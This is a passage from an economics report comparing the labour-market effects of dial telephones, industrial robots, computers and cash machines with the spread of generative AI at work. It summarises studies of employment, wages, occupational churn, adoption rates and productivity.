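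Feigenbaum and Gross think employers created this demand because suitable workers had become easier to find, an example of the reinstatement effect. Newspaper advertisements for typists and waitresses rose by about 20 percent after a switch to dialing, although those for stenographers and secretaries did not. Cheaper telephone service can't explain the new jobs, because telephone companies usually raised their rates when they switched, and dialing saved only about 2.4 seconds a call, or less than an hour and a half a year for each business telephone. In the final version of the study, Feigenbaum and Gross (2024) add that some of the growth came in new categories of work. They found no sign that local wages fell significantly (quoted in Conversable Economist), but wage data for the period are limited.

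In the cities that the Great Depression hit hardest, young women did lose employment after telephone exchanges were automated, and the losses were larger where the slump was deeper. Displaced farmhands had the same trouble in the 1930s. The adjustment was also harder in manufacturing cities, where most employers hired men.

### Women who already worked the switchboards

Researchers usually follow people between censuses by name, which fails for women who married and changed theirs. Feigenbaum and Gross instead used FamilySearch, a public genealogy website where relatives had attached census records to family trees. They started with about 157,000 operators from the 1920 and 1930 censuses and traced about 27,500 of them to the next census. Women with larger families were easier to trace, so the economists gave more weight to underrepresented kinds of women. They compared operators with working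 women of similar age and family circumstances in the same neighborhood, to remove the effects of anything that affected all working women there.

Ten years later, operators whose city had switched were about 8 percentage points, or about a third, less likely to be telephone company operators than those whose city had not. They were also about 4 points less likely to be working at all. That gap was about 7 points for women who had been over 25, and smaller and less certain for younger women. Among those who still had jobs, the typical pay of their occupation had fallen by 5 percent, while it had risen by 8 percent for comparable women elsewhere. These figures use each occupation's median pay in 1940, so they don't capture pay cuts within an occupation.

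Few displaced operators found other work in the telephone industry. Feigenbaum and Gross cite a 1933 government survey of 78 women who had lost operator jobs. A year later, the telephone company had rehired 18 and other employers had hired 33. The other 27 had been hired by neither. In Broadstreet's *Adjusting to Automation*, Feigenbaum describes an Indianapolis newspaper that made light of the losses in 1925 because 25 of the city's 250 displaced operators were about to marry. Census records contain little evidence that losing the job made marriage more likely.

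### Robots in German factories

Industrial robots work without an operator, and factories can reprogram them for different manual tasks, such as welding, painting or packing. Dauth, Findeisen and colleagues (2021), in *The Adjustment of Labor Markets to Robots*, studied the effects of these robots in Germany between 1994 and 2014, using social security records that cover nearly all private-sector employees.

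Nobody had counted robots county by county, so the economists predicted the number from each county's mix of industries. For each industry, they multiplied the national increase in robots per worker by the industry's share of local jobs, then added up the results. If carmakers employ a tenth of a county's workers and add 100 robots per thousand workers nationally, carmaking adds 10 robots per thousand workers to the county's total. The average county's total was 4.6 robots per thousand workers. Strong demand for German goods could have raised both robot purchases and employment, so the economists used robot adoption in other rich countries as an instrument.

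Robots had almost no effect on a county's total employment. Each robot was associated with about 1.7 fewer manufacturing jobs and about 2 more jobs elsewhere, mostly in firms that sell services such as computing, cleaning or security to other businesses. Both figures are uncertain, and neither differs significantly from zero under the more cautious of the two reported margins of error.

People who entered the labor market after 1994 accounted for just over half of the loss of manufacturing jobs, but growth in services gave them other work. Workers who were already in manufacturing in 1994 accounted for about a sixth of the loss. They became less likely to move to another manufacturer but more likely to stay at their original plant. About three quarters of the additional employment at the original plant was in a different occupation, generally one with higher typical pay and less routine work.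 Young people in counties with more robots also earned more university degrees and completed fewer apprenticeships.

Dauth and colleagues then followed about 720,000 manufacturing workers individually. They compared a worker in an industry that added many robots (the 75th percentile) with one in an industry that added few (the 25th). Over twenty years, the first worker spent 171 more days at the original plant. That worker's total earnings were lower by about 9 percent of one year's pay, a difference too small to distinguish from zero. Most incumbents kept their jobs, but machine operators, whose tasks the robots took over most directly, lost about 41 percent of a year's pay, while managers and engineers may have gained slightly.

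### Robots in the United States

Acemoglu and Restrepo (2020) had developed this method in *Robots and Jobs* to study American local labor markets from 1990 to 2007, and their results were bleaker. One more robot per thousand workers lowered the share of an area's population with jobs by 0.39 percentage points, or about six jobs per robot, and lowered wages by 0.77 percent. Other areas benefit from the cheaper goods that robots make, so the estimated national losses are smaller, at 0.2 percentage points in employment, or 3.3 jobs per robot, and 0.42 percent in wages. The national figures depend on a model of how areas trade with one another, so they are less certain than the local ones.

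In the United States, robots hurt routine manual and assembly workers most, but shops, builders and personal services also lost jobs because people who earned less spent less locally. Dauth and colleagues found that robots displaced about half as many factory workers in Germany, where service jobs also grew. Much of the difference between the two countries therefore came from jobs outside factories.

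Acemoglu and Restrepo compared places and did not follow individual workers. Their estimates provide a good deal of evidence about the total job loss in the United States, but very little about how that loss was divided between new and existing workers.

### Why some employers kept their workers

German employers find it costly to dismiss people, and Dauth and colleagues think this is partly why existing workers kept their jobs. Robots increased the number of workers who stayed at their original plant by twice as much in regions with higher union membership as in other regions. Findeisen, Dauth and Schlenker (2025), in *Organized Labor Versus Robots*, studied works councils, which represent employees in dealings with management. When a plant adopted robots, its existing workers were less likely to leave if it had a council, and older workers benefited most. Councils made less difference when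 replacements were hard to hire, presumably because employers then wanted to keep their workers anyway.

Councils protected pay as well as jobs. Oliver Schlenker, one of the study's three economists, says in ZEW's *Technologisation* that robots reduced the wages of blue-collar workers in easily automated jobs by about 3.5 percent, and that councils prevented this. Plants with councils were just as likely to adopt robots as other plants. The share of workers they trained was already about 5 percentage points higher, and Böckler Impuls (2025) reports that the gap temporarily widened to 14.5 points when robots arrived.

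The regional results in Dauth and colleagues' study fit poorly with their conclusion that protecting incumbents shifts losses to young people. Robots reduced manufacturing employment about three times as much in regions with weaker unions as in regions with stronger ones, both among entrants and overall. These estimates are imprecise, and the regions may differ in other ways, but the results provide no evidence that incumbents kept their jobs at the expense of the young.

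How much of a job the machine takes over also matters. Connecting local calls was most of an operator's work, so a dial exchange left little for most operators to do. The remaining work called for experienced operators, and AT&T mostly hired men to maintain the new equipment. A German plant that bought welding robots still needed people for many other tasks, and often needed more of them as output grew. Displaced operators also had few other telephone companies to work for, since AT&T's companies were usually the only ones in a city.

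Timing probably made the difference larger. With 40 percent annual turnover, an exchange that stopped hiring would shrink from 100 operators to about 22 in three years, close to the cut AT&T expected. But callers needed a fully staffed switchboard until the night of the switch, so AT&T could not let the number fall gradually. German plants added robots over two decades and could leave vacancies unfilled as people retired.

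### The seven questions for telephones and robots

National employment figures did not show the effects of dial telephones for years. AT&T opened its first dial exchange in 1919, but the telephone industry employed 35 percent more operators in 1930 than in 1920 because the network was growing. The number fell only in the 1930s. Both robot studies begin after robots were already in use, so neither covers their first years. When Dauth and colleagues ended their comparison in 2007 instead of 2014, the estimated loss of manufacturing jobs per robot was less than a third as large and could have been zero. Either the effects took more than a decade to build up, or the recession after 2007 made them worse.

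| Question | Dial telephones, 1919 to 1940 | Robots in Germany, 1994 to 2014 | Robots in the US, 1990 to 2007 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. How fast did the mix of occupations change? | At once for young women in a city that switched, slowly nationwide | Gradually, from manufacturing to services | Gradually, with losses in assembly and routine manual work |
| 2. Did total employment fall? | Not among young women, except where the Depression was severe | No | Yes, by an estimated 3.3 jobs per robot |
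| 3. Did employers hire less or dismiss people? | Both | Mostly hired less | Unclear, since the study compares places |
| 4. Which age groups lost? | Operators over 25 lost most; younger women found other work | Entrants lost factory jobs but found service jobs | Unclear for entrants and incumbents |
| 5. Which skill and pay levels lost? | Middle-paid operators | Machine operators | Routine manual and other blue-collar workers |
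| 6. Did jobs or wages move? | Jobs; many incumbents moved to lower-paid occupations | Neither in total, but factory jobs fell | Both fell |
| 7. Where did new work appear? | Restaurants and offices | Business services and new tasks in the same plants | Too little nearby to offset the losses |

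## Computers in offices and factories

Computers are an obvious comparison for generative AI because they also handle information and they spread to nearly every office and factory. Dial exchanges and robots each took over a narrower set of tasks. Computers changed the mix of American jobs a great deal, but slowly. In the 2010s, more than thirty years after IBM launched its PC, office support work was shrinking faster than it had in the 2000s.

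### Work that follows rules

*The Skill Content of Recent Technological Change* (Autor, Levy and Murnane, 2003) gives the standard account of how computers affect jobs. It starts with the Jacquard loom of 1801, which wove patterns by following instructions punched on cards. One program, for a silk portrait of the inventor, used more than 10,000 cards. Computing has since become more than a trillion times cheaper, but twentieth-century office computers still needed a programmer to specify what to do in every situation.

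The three economists therefore call a task routine if a machine can do it by following explicit rules. Bookkeeping calculations and moving a windshield into place on an assembly line are both routine in this sense. Many tasks that people find easy are not routine. Most adults can drive through city traffic or read the handwriting on a check, but in 2003 nobody could write down the rules for doing so.

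On this account, computers replace people at routine tasks and make them more productive at solving problems and communicating. A lawyer does better research, for example, when a computer has searched the literature thoroughly. In the economists' model, output Q depends on routine labor R, computing C and nonroutine labor N:

Q = (R + C)^(1 − β) × N^β

The exponent β lies between 0 and 1 and measures how much nonroutine work matters. The formula adds routine labor to computing, so employers pay no more for routine work than for the computing that could replace it. If β is 0.5 and the price of computing falls by 10 percent, pay for routine work also falls by 10 percent. Pay for nonroutine work rises by about 11 percent, because each problem-solver has more information to draw on. Some workers switch from routine to nonroutine tasks. Companies do more routine processing than before, but computers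 do all of the extra work.

### What people did at work, 1960 to 1998

To test the model, the economists measured the tasks in each job using the *Dictionary of Occupational Titles*, a reference book for which Department of Labor examiners had observed workplaces and rated more than 12,000 occupations on 44 characteristics. The economists measured routine thinking by how much a job required keeping to set limits and standards, and nonroutine work with people by how much it involved directing and planning. They matched these ratings to census and survey records of workers in 140 industries, then converted the ratings to percentiles, setting the 1960 average at 50.

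Between 1970 and 1998 the average for routine thinking fell by 8.7 points and the average for routine manual work by 4.3. Directing and planning rose by 11.5 points and mathematical reasoning by 6.8. Both kinds of routine work had grown in the 1960s and began to decline at about the time employers started investing heavily in computers.

Americans were also getting more education, and more women were taking paid jobs, so the economists compared industries. An industry whose workforce did 10 percentage points more routine work than another's in 1960 had about 13 points more of its workers using computers on the job in 1997. In each decade from the 1970s to the 1990s, the industries that computerized fastest also moved furthest away from routine work. There was no such relationship in the 1960s. This is reassuring, because if those industries had already been moving away from routine work for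 other reasons, the shift would probably have shown up then. The later shift also appeared among workers with the same amount of schooling, and it held when the economists adjusted for imports and exports.

Much of the change happened within occupations whose names stayed the same. In 1976 the Department of Labor described secretaries as people who typed, took shorthand and dealt with callers. Its 2000 description included training new staff and doing research on the internet. Autor, Levy and Murnane attribute almost half of the overall effect on demand for educated workers to such changes, which a count of workers by occupation would not show.

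In "The Skill Content of Recent Technological Change" (2003), the economists David Autor, Frank Levy and Richard Murnane estimate that the shift away from routine tasks can explain about 60 percent of the growth in demand for college-educated workers, relative to others, between 1970 and 1998. They caution that this calculation assumes that buying computers caused the tasks to change, although managers may have decided on both together. The results also depend on the choice of job ratings. When the economists combined several ratings into a broader measure of routine thinking, its link with computers was statistically significant only in the 1990s.

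The boundary between routine and nonroutine work has moved since 2003. The economists quoted a computer scientist who observed that the language programs of the time failed on idioms and metaphors, but generative AI handles both.

### The shrinking middle

Routine tasks were most common in clerical and production jobs, which paid middling wages. Managers and professionals did mostly nonroutine mental work. Cleaners, cooks and home health aides earned little, but their work required them to move around unpredictable places and respond to people. Computers neither replaced nor greatly helped them. Deming (2015) describes the result, job polarization, as a "hollowing out" of the labor market that began in the 1990s.

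Polarization did not last. Deming and colleagues sorted occupations by average pay and found strong employment growth at both ends from 2000 to 2010, but a much weaker pattern from 2010 to 2016. From 2016 to 2022, low-paid and middle-paid occupations each lost about 2 percentage points of their share of employment, while high-paid ones gained slightly more than 4. Growth in low-paid service jobs had already stalled in the early 2010s, which the economists attribute mainly to rising wages for such work, with technology playing at most an indirect part.

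In factories, computer-controlled machine tools let workers program jobs such as cutting valves. The machines replaced skilled production workers and produced data that made analysts and managers more valuable. Blue-collar work of all kinds provided about 40 percent of jobs until 1960. Its share then fell by about 4 points a decade, reaching 20 percent by 2010.

Clerical work grew before it shrank. Earlier office technology had increased the demand for clerks, and administrative jobs multiplied between 1940 and 1970. The share of Americans working in office and administrative support later fell by 12 percent in the decade to 2012 and by 22 percent in the decade to 2022. At those rates, an occupation group that started with 100 of every 1,000 jobs would have had 88 after ten years and about 69 after twenty. Secretarial and billing jobs shrank much more, losing over half their share of employment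 since 1990.

As with farming, even the faster clerical decline was slow enough for employers to manage mostly by not replacing people who retired. In 1984 only a quarter of employed adults used a computer at work, and most of the technology's effect on clerks was still to come.

### Bank tellers and cash machines

Economists often mention bank tellers as workers who survived automation. American banks installed the first automated teller machines in the 1970s and added them rapidly from the mid-1990s. The machines dispensed cash and took deposits, two of a teller's most common tasks. Yet Bessen (2015), in *Toil and Technology*, found that the number of teller jobs did not fall as banks installed more than 400,000 machines. According to Conversable Economist's *ATMs and a Rising Number of Bank Tellers* (2015), it rose slightly.

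Bessen's explanation is that cash machines made branches cheaper to run, so banks opened more of them. If machines let a bank with 10 branches cut its tellers from 12 to 8 per branch, for example, it would need 15 branches to keep all 120 tellers employed. But some of the new branches, and the teller jobs in them, would probably have appeared without cash machines. Narayanan, Ratnadiwakara and Strahan note in *How Technology Hits Our Local Bank Branches* that branch numbers had been growing for nearly half a century, helped by deregulation and the mergers that followed in the 1980s and 1990s.

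The expansion ended around 2010, when the country had more than 90,000 branches. Closures have exceeded openings every year since, and about 20,000 branches have gone. Narayanan and colleagues attribute much of the decline to mobile banking. Younger and better-educated customers moved their money by phone and visited branches less, and banks closed branches fastest where customers were quickest to switch accounts for a better interest rate. Unlike cash machines, which had made branches cheaper to run, phones gave many customers no reason to visit one.

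Teller employment then fell much faster than official forecasters expected. An older government profile, reproduced by CareerPlanner, listed 502,700 tellers in 2016 and projected a loss of 41,700 jobs by 2026. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Tellers*, a profile updated in August 2026, lists 339,200 in 2025. The loss by 2025 was already about four times the forecast for 2026. The Bureau expects another 13 percent fall by 2035, partly because one teller can now serve several branches by video.

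Most of the future decline can happen without layoffs. The Bureau expects banks to lose about 4,500 teller jobs a year and still hire about 26,800 people a year to replace those who leave. But newcomers will have fewer openings. Kiernan reports in *The Case of the Vanishing Teller* that job advertisements for tellers have dropped by almost two-thirds since 2010, and that 83 percent of tellers have no bachelor's degree. Banks have created broader jobs that combine service with selling loans and accounts, but typical pay for these jobs has fallen from nearly $70,000 in the early 2010s to about $52,000.

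For more than thirty years, the evidence supported the view that cash machines did not harm tellers. But steady employment in an exposed occupation shows only that demand has kept up so far, and it may not keep up when the next technology arrives.

### Why some clerks earned more and others less

Employment in routine occupations fell, but pay did not fall consistently, even though it should have if computers lower the value of routine work. Autor and Thompson (2025) explain this in *Expertise* by looking at the tasks that people still do after automation.

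They assume that every worker in an occupation must be able to do all the tasks that remain. Pay therefore falls when machines take over the expert tasks and rises when they take over the simple ones, as with the insurance clerks described earlier. Employment rises in the first case and falls in the second, because more people qualify for the easier job and fewer for the harder one.

Accounting clerks and inventory clerks both did a lot of routine work in 1980, and computers took over much of it. The two occupations then moved in opposite directions:

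| | Accounting clerks | Inventory clerks |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks that computers took over | Mostly simple, such as basic bookkeeping | Mostly expert, such as checking prices against official minimums |
| Tasks that remained | Solving problems and making decisions | Counting, stocking and weighing goods |
| Jobs, 1980 to 2018 | 1.62 million to 1.11 million | 0.54 million to 1.48 million |
| Average hourly pay after inflation | $13.07 to $18.17 | $14.30 to $12.43 |

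*Beyond Job Displacement* (Autor and Thompson, 2026) reports that accounting clerks' pay rose by 39 percent while their numbers fell by 32 percent, and that inventory clerks' pay fell by 13 percent while their numbers rose by 175 percent. A forecaster who knew only that computers could do much of both jobs would have made the same prediction for each and been badly wrong about at least one.

The economists compared 303 occupations, because two can't establish a general rule. To measure expertise, they scored the words in official task descriptions. A word such as "conduit" counts as expert because it is rare in ordinary reading and appears mainly in one field. They then used a language model to match task descriptions from 1977 with those from 2018 by meaning, to see which tasks each occupation had lost and gained. Occupations that lost simple tasks or gained expert ones tended to see pay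 rise and employment fall relative to others. Those that lost expert tasks or gained simple ones tended to see the reverse. Separately, occupations that gained tasks overall tended to grow.

The economists also predicted how each occupation's expertise would have changed if the occupation had changed only by losing every routine task it had in 1977. This prediction uses no information from later years, yet it matched the direction in which both expertise and pay moved over the next four decades. That match is the best reason to think automation caused at least part of the pattern.

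The word-based measure is rough. It rates dental assistants well above computer scientists, and it underrates executives because their task descriptions are vague. The changes in the two clerk occupations may also have other causes. Autor and Thompson acknowledge that accounting clerks may have declined because businesses needed only so much bookkeeping, just as people needed only so much food. Inventory clerks probably benefited from online shopping, which Deming and colleagues credit with creating jobs for people who stock shelves and fill orders. The broader pattern across occupations remains, but these explanations make the clerks a weaker example of it.

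### New firms and new job titles

Much of the employment growth of the computer era came from firms that did not exist when it began. Esposito and Zhang used census records to group employers by when they first hired anyone. Firms that started in 1978 or later had 2.55 million workers in 1978 and 45.68 million, or 42 percent of all payroll jobs, in 1998. Older firms lost 5.69 million jobs over the same period. Many start-ups failed, but each year's new firms together still had about 80 percent of their original jobs five years later.

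Firms open and close with or without computers, and Esposito and Zhang concede that the totals do not identify an effect of technology. They therefore compared 84 industries by how closely their workers' tasks resembled automation patents from the 1980s.

Established firms in exposed industries shrank first. In an industry one standard deviation more exposed than average, established firms had lost an extra 5 percent of the industry's 1978 employment by 1982, with a margin of error of nearly 4 points, and new firms had offset less than one point of that loss. By 1998 the estimated loss at established firms was 9.4 percent and the gain at new firms 5.9 percent, but the margins of error had grown to about 13 and 14 points. The early losses are reasonably well established, but the evidence for the later growth of new firms is only suggestive.

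There are also reasons to doubt that computers caused the early losses. A deep recession in 1982 hit some American industries much harder than others, and the patents date from the same years as the job losses they are supposed to explain. When the economists instead used the amount of routine thinking in each industry, which is closer to what computers could do, they found only small and uncertain differences.

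Other new work takes the form of new job titles, which the study *New Frontiers* by Autor, Chin and colleagues tracked through census lists. Esposito and Zhang calculate from its data that titles added during the 1980s accounted for 3.8 percent of work in 1990, and titles added during the 1990s accounted for 11.4 percent of work in 2000. Titles added since 2000 accounted for 9.9 percent of work in 2018, although that figure covers 18 years rather than 10. On these figures, most new work arrived more than a decade after the first mass-market personal computers.

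A 2011 study by the economist Jeffrey Lin, cited by Esposito and Zhang, found the reverse order. Using other lists of job titles as its baseline, it estimated that new work fell from 8.2 percent of employment in 1990 to 4.4 percent in 2000. Such results depend heavily on when officials revise their lists, so the exact timing of new work in the computer era remains uncertain.

Researchers agree more on which occupations gained. *New Frontiers* found that between 1940 and 1980 inventions tended to automate production work and to increase what clerks could offer. In later decades, information technology and new business methods increased what managers and professionals could offer. By 2018, about 74 percent of professional work was in job titles that had not existed in 1940, compared with about 60 percent of all work.

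### The seven questions for computers

Most of the well-known effects of computers appeared after 1985, and AI is now at roughly the stage computers had reached that year. The question therefore needs separate answers for the early years and the long run.

| Question | First years, 1977 to about 1985 | By the 2010s |
|---|---|---|
| 1. How fast did the mix of occupations change? | Slowly, although routine work had begun to shrink | Clerical and production work had shrunk greatly, yet 1990 to 2017 was the most stable period since 1880 |
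| 2. Did total employment fall? | No lasting fall | No; private firms added about 1.8 million jobs a year from 1982 to 1998 |
| 3. Did employers hire less or dismiss people? | Established firms in exposed industries shrank, but the records do not show how | Clerical decline was slow enough for retirement and turnover to absorb much of it |
| 4. Which age groups lost? | Not measured | Little direct evidence, though banks offered fewer entry-level teller jobs |
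| 5. Which skill and pay levels lost? | Workers doing routine tasks, but less than in later decades | Middle-paid clerical and production workers; professionals gained, and low-paid service jobs grew until about 2010 |
| 6. Did jobs or wages move? | Unclear | Both, often in opposite directions within an occupation |
| 7. Where did new work appear? | Largely in new firms; new job titles were still few on one estimate | Professional, managerial and technical jobs |

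## How fast AI has spread and jobs have changed, compared with earlier technologies

In 2024, economists asked American workers almost the same question about generative AI that the Census Bureau first asked about computers in 1984. AI has reached workers faster than computers did, but the mix of American occupations has changed only slightly faster than it did when computers and the internet arrived.

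### Computers, the internet and AI at work

Bick, Blandin and Deming (2024), in *The Rapid Adoption of Generative AI*, copied the Bureau's wording for an online survey of Americans aged 18 to 64, which they have repeated every quarter since mid-2024. Esposito and Zhang compare the results with the Bureau's figures for computers and the internet. The table below gives two ages for computers and AI, one counted from the first usable product (the 1977 machines and GPT-2) and the other from the product that became the mass standard (the IBM PC and ChatGPT). The internet's age is counted only from April 1995, when the US government opened it to commercial traffic.

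| Technology and date | Workers using it for their job | Years since first usable product | Years since mass standard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computers, 1984 | 25% | 7 | 3 |
| Computers, 1989 | 37% | 12 | 8 |
| Computers, 1993 | 46% | 16 | 12 |
| Internet, 1997 | 16% | 2 to 3 | 2 to 3 |
| Internet, 2001 | 42% | 6 | 6 |
| Generative AI, mid-2024 | 33% | 5 | Under 2 |
| Generative AI, second quarter of 2026 | 45% | 7 | 3½ |

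AI has spread faster than computers did, whether counted from GPT-2 or ChatGPT, but the starting point determines whether it has spread faster than the internet or only about as fast. Counting from GPT-2, AI reached 45 percent in seven years, compared with 25 percent for computers at the same age and 42 percent for the internet at six years. Counting from ChatGPT, AI reached 45 percent in three and a half years, while the internet took six years to reach about the same level and computers took twelve. Even the comparison least favorable to AI, which counts from GPT-2 for AI and from the IBM PC for computers, puts AI ahead, at 45 percent after seven years against 37 percent after eight.

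Bick and colleagues measure adoption from the releases of ChatGPT and the IBM PC, the first computer to sell more than a million units. They acknowledge that starting in 1977 would make computer adoption look slower. They say they chose their dates partly by asking ChatGPT when the first mass-market product of each kind appeared.

The estimates for AI have also changed. The February 2025 version of the study found that 26.5 percent of workers used generative AI for their job in late 2024, and concluded that it was spreading through workplaces about as fast as the PC had. In *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Adoption Rate for Work*, the data series they now maintain, Bick, Blandin and Deming put the share at 33 percent for the third quarter of 2024 and 31 percent for the fourth. The 2026 journal version of *The Rapid Adoption of Generative AI* concludes that AI spread faster than the PC.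 Revising the 2024 estimate by five or six points was enough to change the conclusion, but the gap between AI and the PC is now too wide for another revision of that size to reverse it.

People who join online survey panels may also be unusually comfortable with technology. Bick and colleagues therefore checked their results against a Pew Research Center survey that recruited people by postal address and included some without internet access. Pew found that 27 percent of adults under 65 had used ChatGPT by February 2024. Bick and colleagues' figure for later that year was 29 percent, so their panel does not seem badly skewed.

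AI's lead over the PC is much larger outside work. About 34 percent of adults used generative AI outside their jobs in late 2024, whereas only 5 percent used a computer at home three years after IBM launched its PC. Computers were expensive, while chatbots are free or cheap. Esposito and Zhang measure AI adoption from the release of GPT-2. On that timeline, the share of adults using AI after five or six years was about the same as the share of households with internet access after five. Computer ownership took 22 years to reach that level, and electric service took 26.

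Comparing AI use at work with computer use at home can exaggerate how much faster AI has spread. The *Anthropic Economic Index report* (2025), from the company that makes the chatbot Claude, calls the speed of AI adoption unprecedented. It notes that 40 percent of US employees used AI at work, and that computers took twenty years after 1981 to reach most homes. But computers spread faster at work, where nearly half of workers used them by 1993.

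Early users of AI and of computers had similar levels of education. Workers with a bachelor's degree were about twice as likely as others to use a computer in 1984 and to use AI in 2024. Women were 6 percentage points more likely than men to use computers, largely because secretaries adopted them early, but men are 7.5 points more likely than women to use AI. Secretarial work later lost more than half its share of employment, so early use of a technology does not show that a job is safe from it.

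### Occasional and daily use

A worker who reports using AI may use it all day or once a month. In the February 2025 version of Bick and colleagues' study, only 9 percent of workers used it every workday, about a third of those who used it at all. Tech Newsday's *AI use hits 50% of U.S. workforce* reports that in a February 2026 Gallup survey of 23,717 employees, half used AI at work but only 13 percent did so daily.

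If we count only daily users, the ranking reverses. More than three years after ChatGPT's release, the share of workers using AI daily was about half the share who used computers three years after the IBM PC's release. This comparison somewhat favors computers, because the Census Bureau did not ask in 1984 how often people used them, and some of that 25 percent must have used them only occasionally. But a billing clerk with a computer in 1984 probably spent much of the day using it.

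Hours of use show how much workers use AI better than a count of users. The FRED Blog's *Does generative AI save time at work?*, which draws on the same quarterly survey, reports that workers used AI in 4.1 percent of all work hours in the third quarter of 2024 and 6.3 percent in the second quarter of 2026. The latest figure equals about two and a half hours of a 40-hour week, averaged over all workers, including those who never use AI. According to the St. Louis Fed's *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (2026), at least a fifth of workers use AI in more than 80 percent of occupations, but only 40 percent of occupations have at least half of their workers using it.

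Companies have adopted AI more slowly than their employees have. Esposito and Zhang report from a Census Bureau survey that 3.7 percent of employers used AI to produce goods or services in September 2023 and 10 percent in October 2025. The Bureau then broadened the question to AI use in any business function, and by that measure the share rose from 17 percent to 24 percent by October 2026. Esposito and Zhang observe that 24 percent is close to the share of workers who used computers in 1984, but the AI survey counts businesses rather than workers, so a business with three employees weighs as much as one with thirty thousand. Electricity had spread less in production at a similar age, with motors supplying a tenth of factory power eight years after the Niagara line opened.

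The gap between workers' and firms' adoption of AI matters for jobs. An insurance clerk who drafts letters faster with a free chatbot does not change how many clerks the office employs. That number changes when a manager notices the spare time and reorganizes the work, or stops replacing clerks who leave.

### Occupational churn since 1880

Occupational churn, the sum of the gains and losses in each occupation group's share of employment, is the longest available measure of how fast work has changed. In the example from Deming and colleagues, the share of sales jobs fell by 1.7 percentage points between 2012 and 2022 and the share of business jobs rose by 1.4, which makes 3.1 points of churn. Shares add up to 100 percent, so other groups must have gained a net 0.3 points. If a single group gained all of that and nothing else changed, total churn would be 3.4 points, and 1.7 percent of jobs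 would have moved from one group to another.

Deming and colleagues sorted jobs into 20 groups and calculated churn from census records back to 1880. The three decades from 1940 to 1970 were the most volatile. Farming's share of jobs fell by more than 13 percentage points, and transportation's fell from 15 to 8 percent as Americans moved from railroads to cars. Construction, repair, professional and office jobs grew. Churn was also higher from 1880 to 1900, when farming's share fell by nearly 8 points, than in any decade of the computer era. However, the economists had no data for 1890 and had to treat those twenty years as one period. Churn was low between 2000 and 2010 and lower still in the 1990s and from 2010 to 2019.

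The decade before the pandemic is a reason to be cautious about forecasts. A widely cited study from the 2010s estimated that computers could soon take over nearly half of American jobs, but that decade was one of the calmest on record for the job market.

If the final period runs from 2010 to 2022 instead of ending in 2019, churn is higher than in any period since the 1970s. A separate survey that runs to 2024 gives a slightly higher figure. Part of the increase arises because twelve years allow more change than nine. Much of the rest reflects trends that began before generative AI chatbots were available. Retail sales jobs fell from 7.5 to 5.7 percent of employment between 2013 and 2023 as shopping moved online. Scientific and technical jobs, mostly in computing, rose from 6.5 percent of employment in 2010 to nearly 10 percent in 2024. Deming and colleagues suspect that older AI that recommends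 products and manages stock contributed to the decline in retail. They do not know how much of the acceleration was a temporary effect of the pandemic. Generative AI cannot explain churn up to 2022, since ChatGPT came out only at the end of that year.

### The job mix after ChatGPT

Researchers at Brookings and the Budget Lab at Yale found that the mix of occupations changed marginally faster in the 33 months after ChatGPT's release than in similar periods after computers and the internet arrived. But the change had sped up before ChatGPT's release, so they doubt that AI is the main cause. That timing fits the rise in churn that Deming and colleagues found by 2022.

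A repeat of the farm transition would look modest over 33 months, particularly in a job market that was already changing faster than usual. When farming was shrinking by 4 points a decade, it lost about 1.1 points every 33 months, which adds about 2.2 points of churn once the matching gains elsewhere are included. The comparison is therefore good evidence against a sudden collapse in office work, but much weaker evidence against the start of a long decline.

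It could also miss losses among young workers. Suppose an occupation group provides 5 percent of all jobs, a tenth of its workers are under 26, and employers cut the number of these young workers by a fifth. The group's share of employment would fall by only 0.1 points. By comparison, the share of employment in sales fell by 1.7 points in the decade to 2022, for reasons unrelated to chatbots. The Brookings researchers accept this limitation and say their results are consistent with evidence that AI may be adding to unemployment among people early in their careers.

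Their data also stop in about August 2025, when around 37 percent of workers used generative AI for their job. That share has since risen by about eight points.

### Productivity so far

If AI were replacing workers on a large scale and doing their work well, output per hour should be growing unusually fast. Newsroom America's *US Productivity Rises 3.6% in Third Quarter of 2026* (2026) reports that output per hour at American businesses outside farming grew at an annual rate of 3.6 percent in the latest quarter. In manufacturing, the rate was only 0.3 percent. Quarterly figures vary a good deal, however, and the nonfarm rate was 5.2 percent in the third quarter of 2025 and 1.4 percent in the second quarter of 2026.

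Productivity growth is steadier over a full year, and the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent* puts it at 2.1 percent for the year to the third quarter of 2026. That is about average for the current business cycle, which began at the end of 2019, since the bureau had earlier estimated the cycle's average growth at 2.2 percent a year. CME Group, which runs financial exchanges, lists growth of 2.0 percent in 2023, 3.0 percent in 2024 and 2.2 percent in 2025. Federal government layoffs and a long shutdown held down the 2025 figure. These numbers show no clear acceleration, though they don't rule out a small contribution from AI.

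Workers' estimates suggest that AI's contribution to productivity growth should still be small. The FRED Blog reports that AI saved 1.6 percent of all work hours in the third quarter of 2024 and 2.2 percent in the second quarter of 2026. If workers had turned every saved hour into extra output, productivity growth would have been about a third of a percentage point a year higher. Some of the saved time presumably went into longer breaks or more careful work instead. Even the full third of a point would be hard to see, because productivity growth varied by a full point between 2023 and 2024.

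Evidence on whether AI has made companies more productive is mixed. Tech Newsday cites a National Bureau of Economic Research survey in which more than 80 percent of companies using AI had not yet seen productivity gains from lower costs or better use of staff. TechInformed describes a Federal Reserve Bank of Atlanta working paper that did find gains. These varied by industry and were forecast to be stronger in 2026, especially in finance and highly skilled services.

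Electricity and computers also took a long time to affect these statistics. Electricity's large contribution to manufacturing productivity came in the 1920s, more than twenty years after the Niagara line opened. In 1987 the economist Robert Solow joked that the computer age was visible everywhere except in the productivity statistics.

Deming and colleagues explain such delays with a J-curve. Firms must first spend money and working hours on training, software and reorganizing work, so productivity grows slowly until that investment produces results. In 2024 they predicted that AI would at first bring rising investment and slow productivity growth. Esposito and Zhang cite figures showing that US private investment in AI rose from $109 billion in 2024 to $286 billion in 2025, while productivity growth stayed near its average. The prediction has held so far, but the pattern would look the same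 if AI never raised productivity much. In late 2028, AI will be as old as computers were when Solow made his joke, counting from ChatGPT and the IBM PC. Counting from GPT-2 and the computers of 1977, it will reach that age in 2029.

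## Scores of how exposed each occupation is to AI

National statistics show how fast the mix of jobs is changing but not whether AI is responsible, so economists rank occupations by how much of the work AI could do or speed up, then check whether the high-ranked occupations have fared differently from the rest. Many payroll studies since 2022 depend on these rankings. Researchers also built several rankings before 2022, when computers and robots were the main guide to what machines could do at work. Those rankings were forecasts based on past automation, and we can now check them.

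### Building a score from a list of tasks

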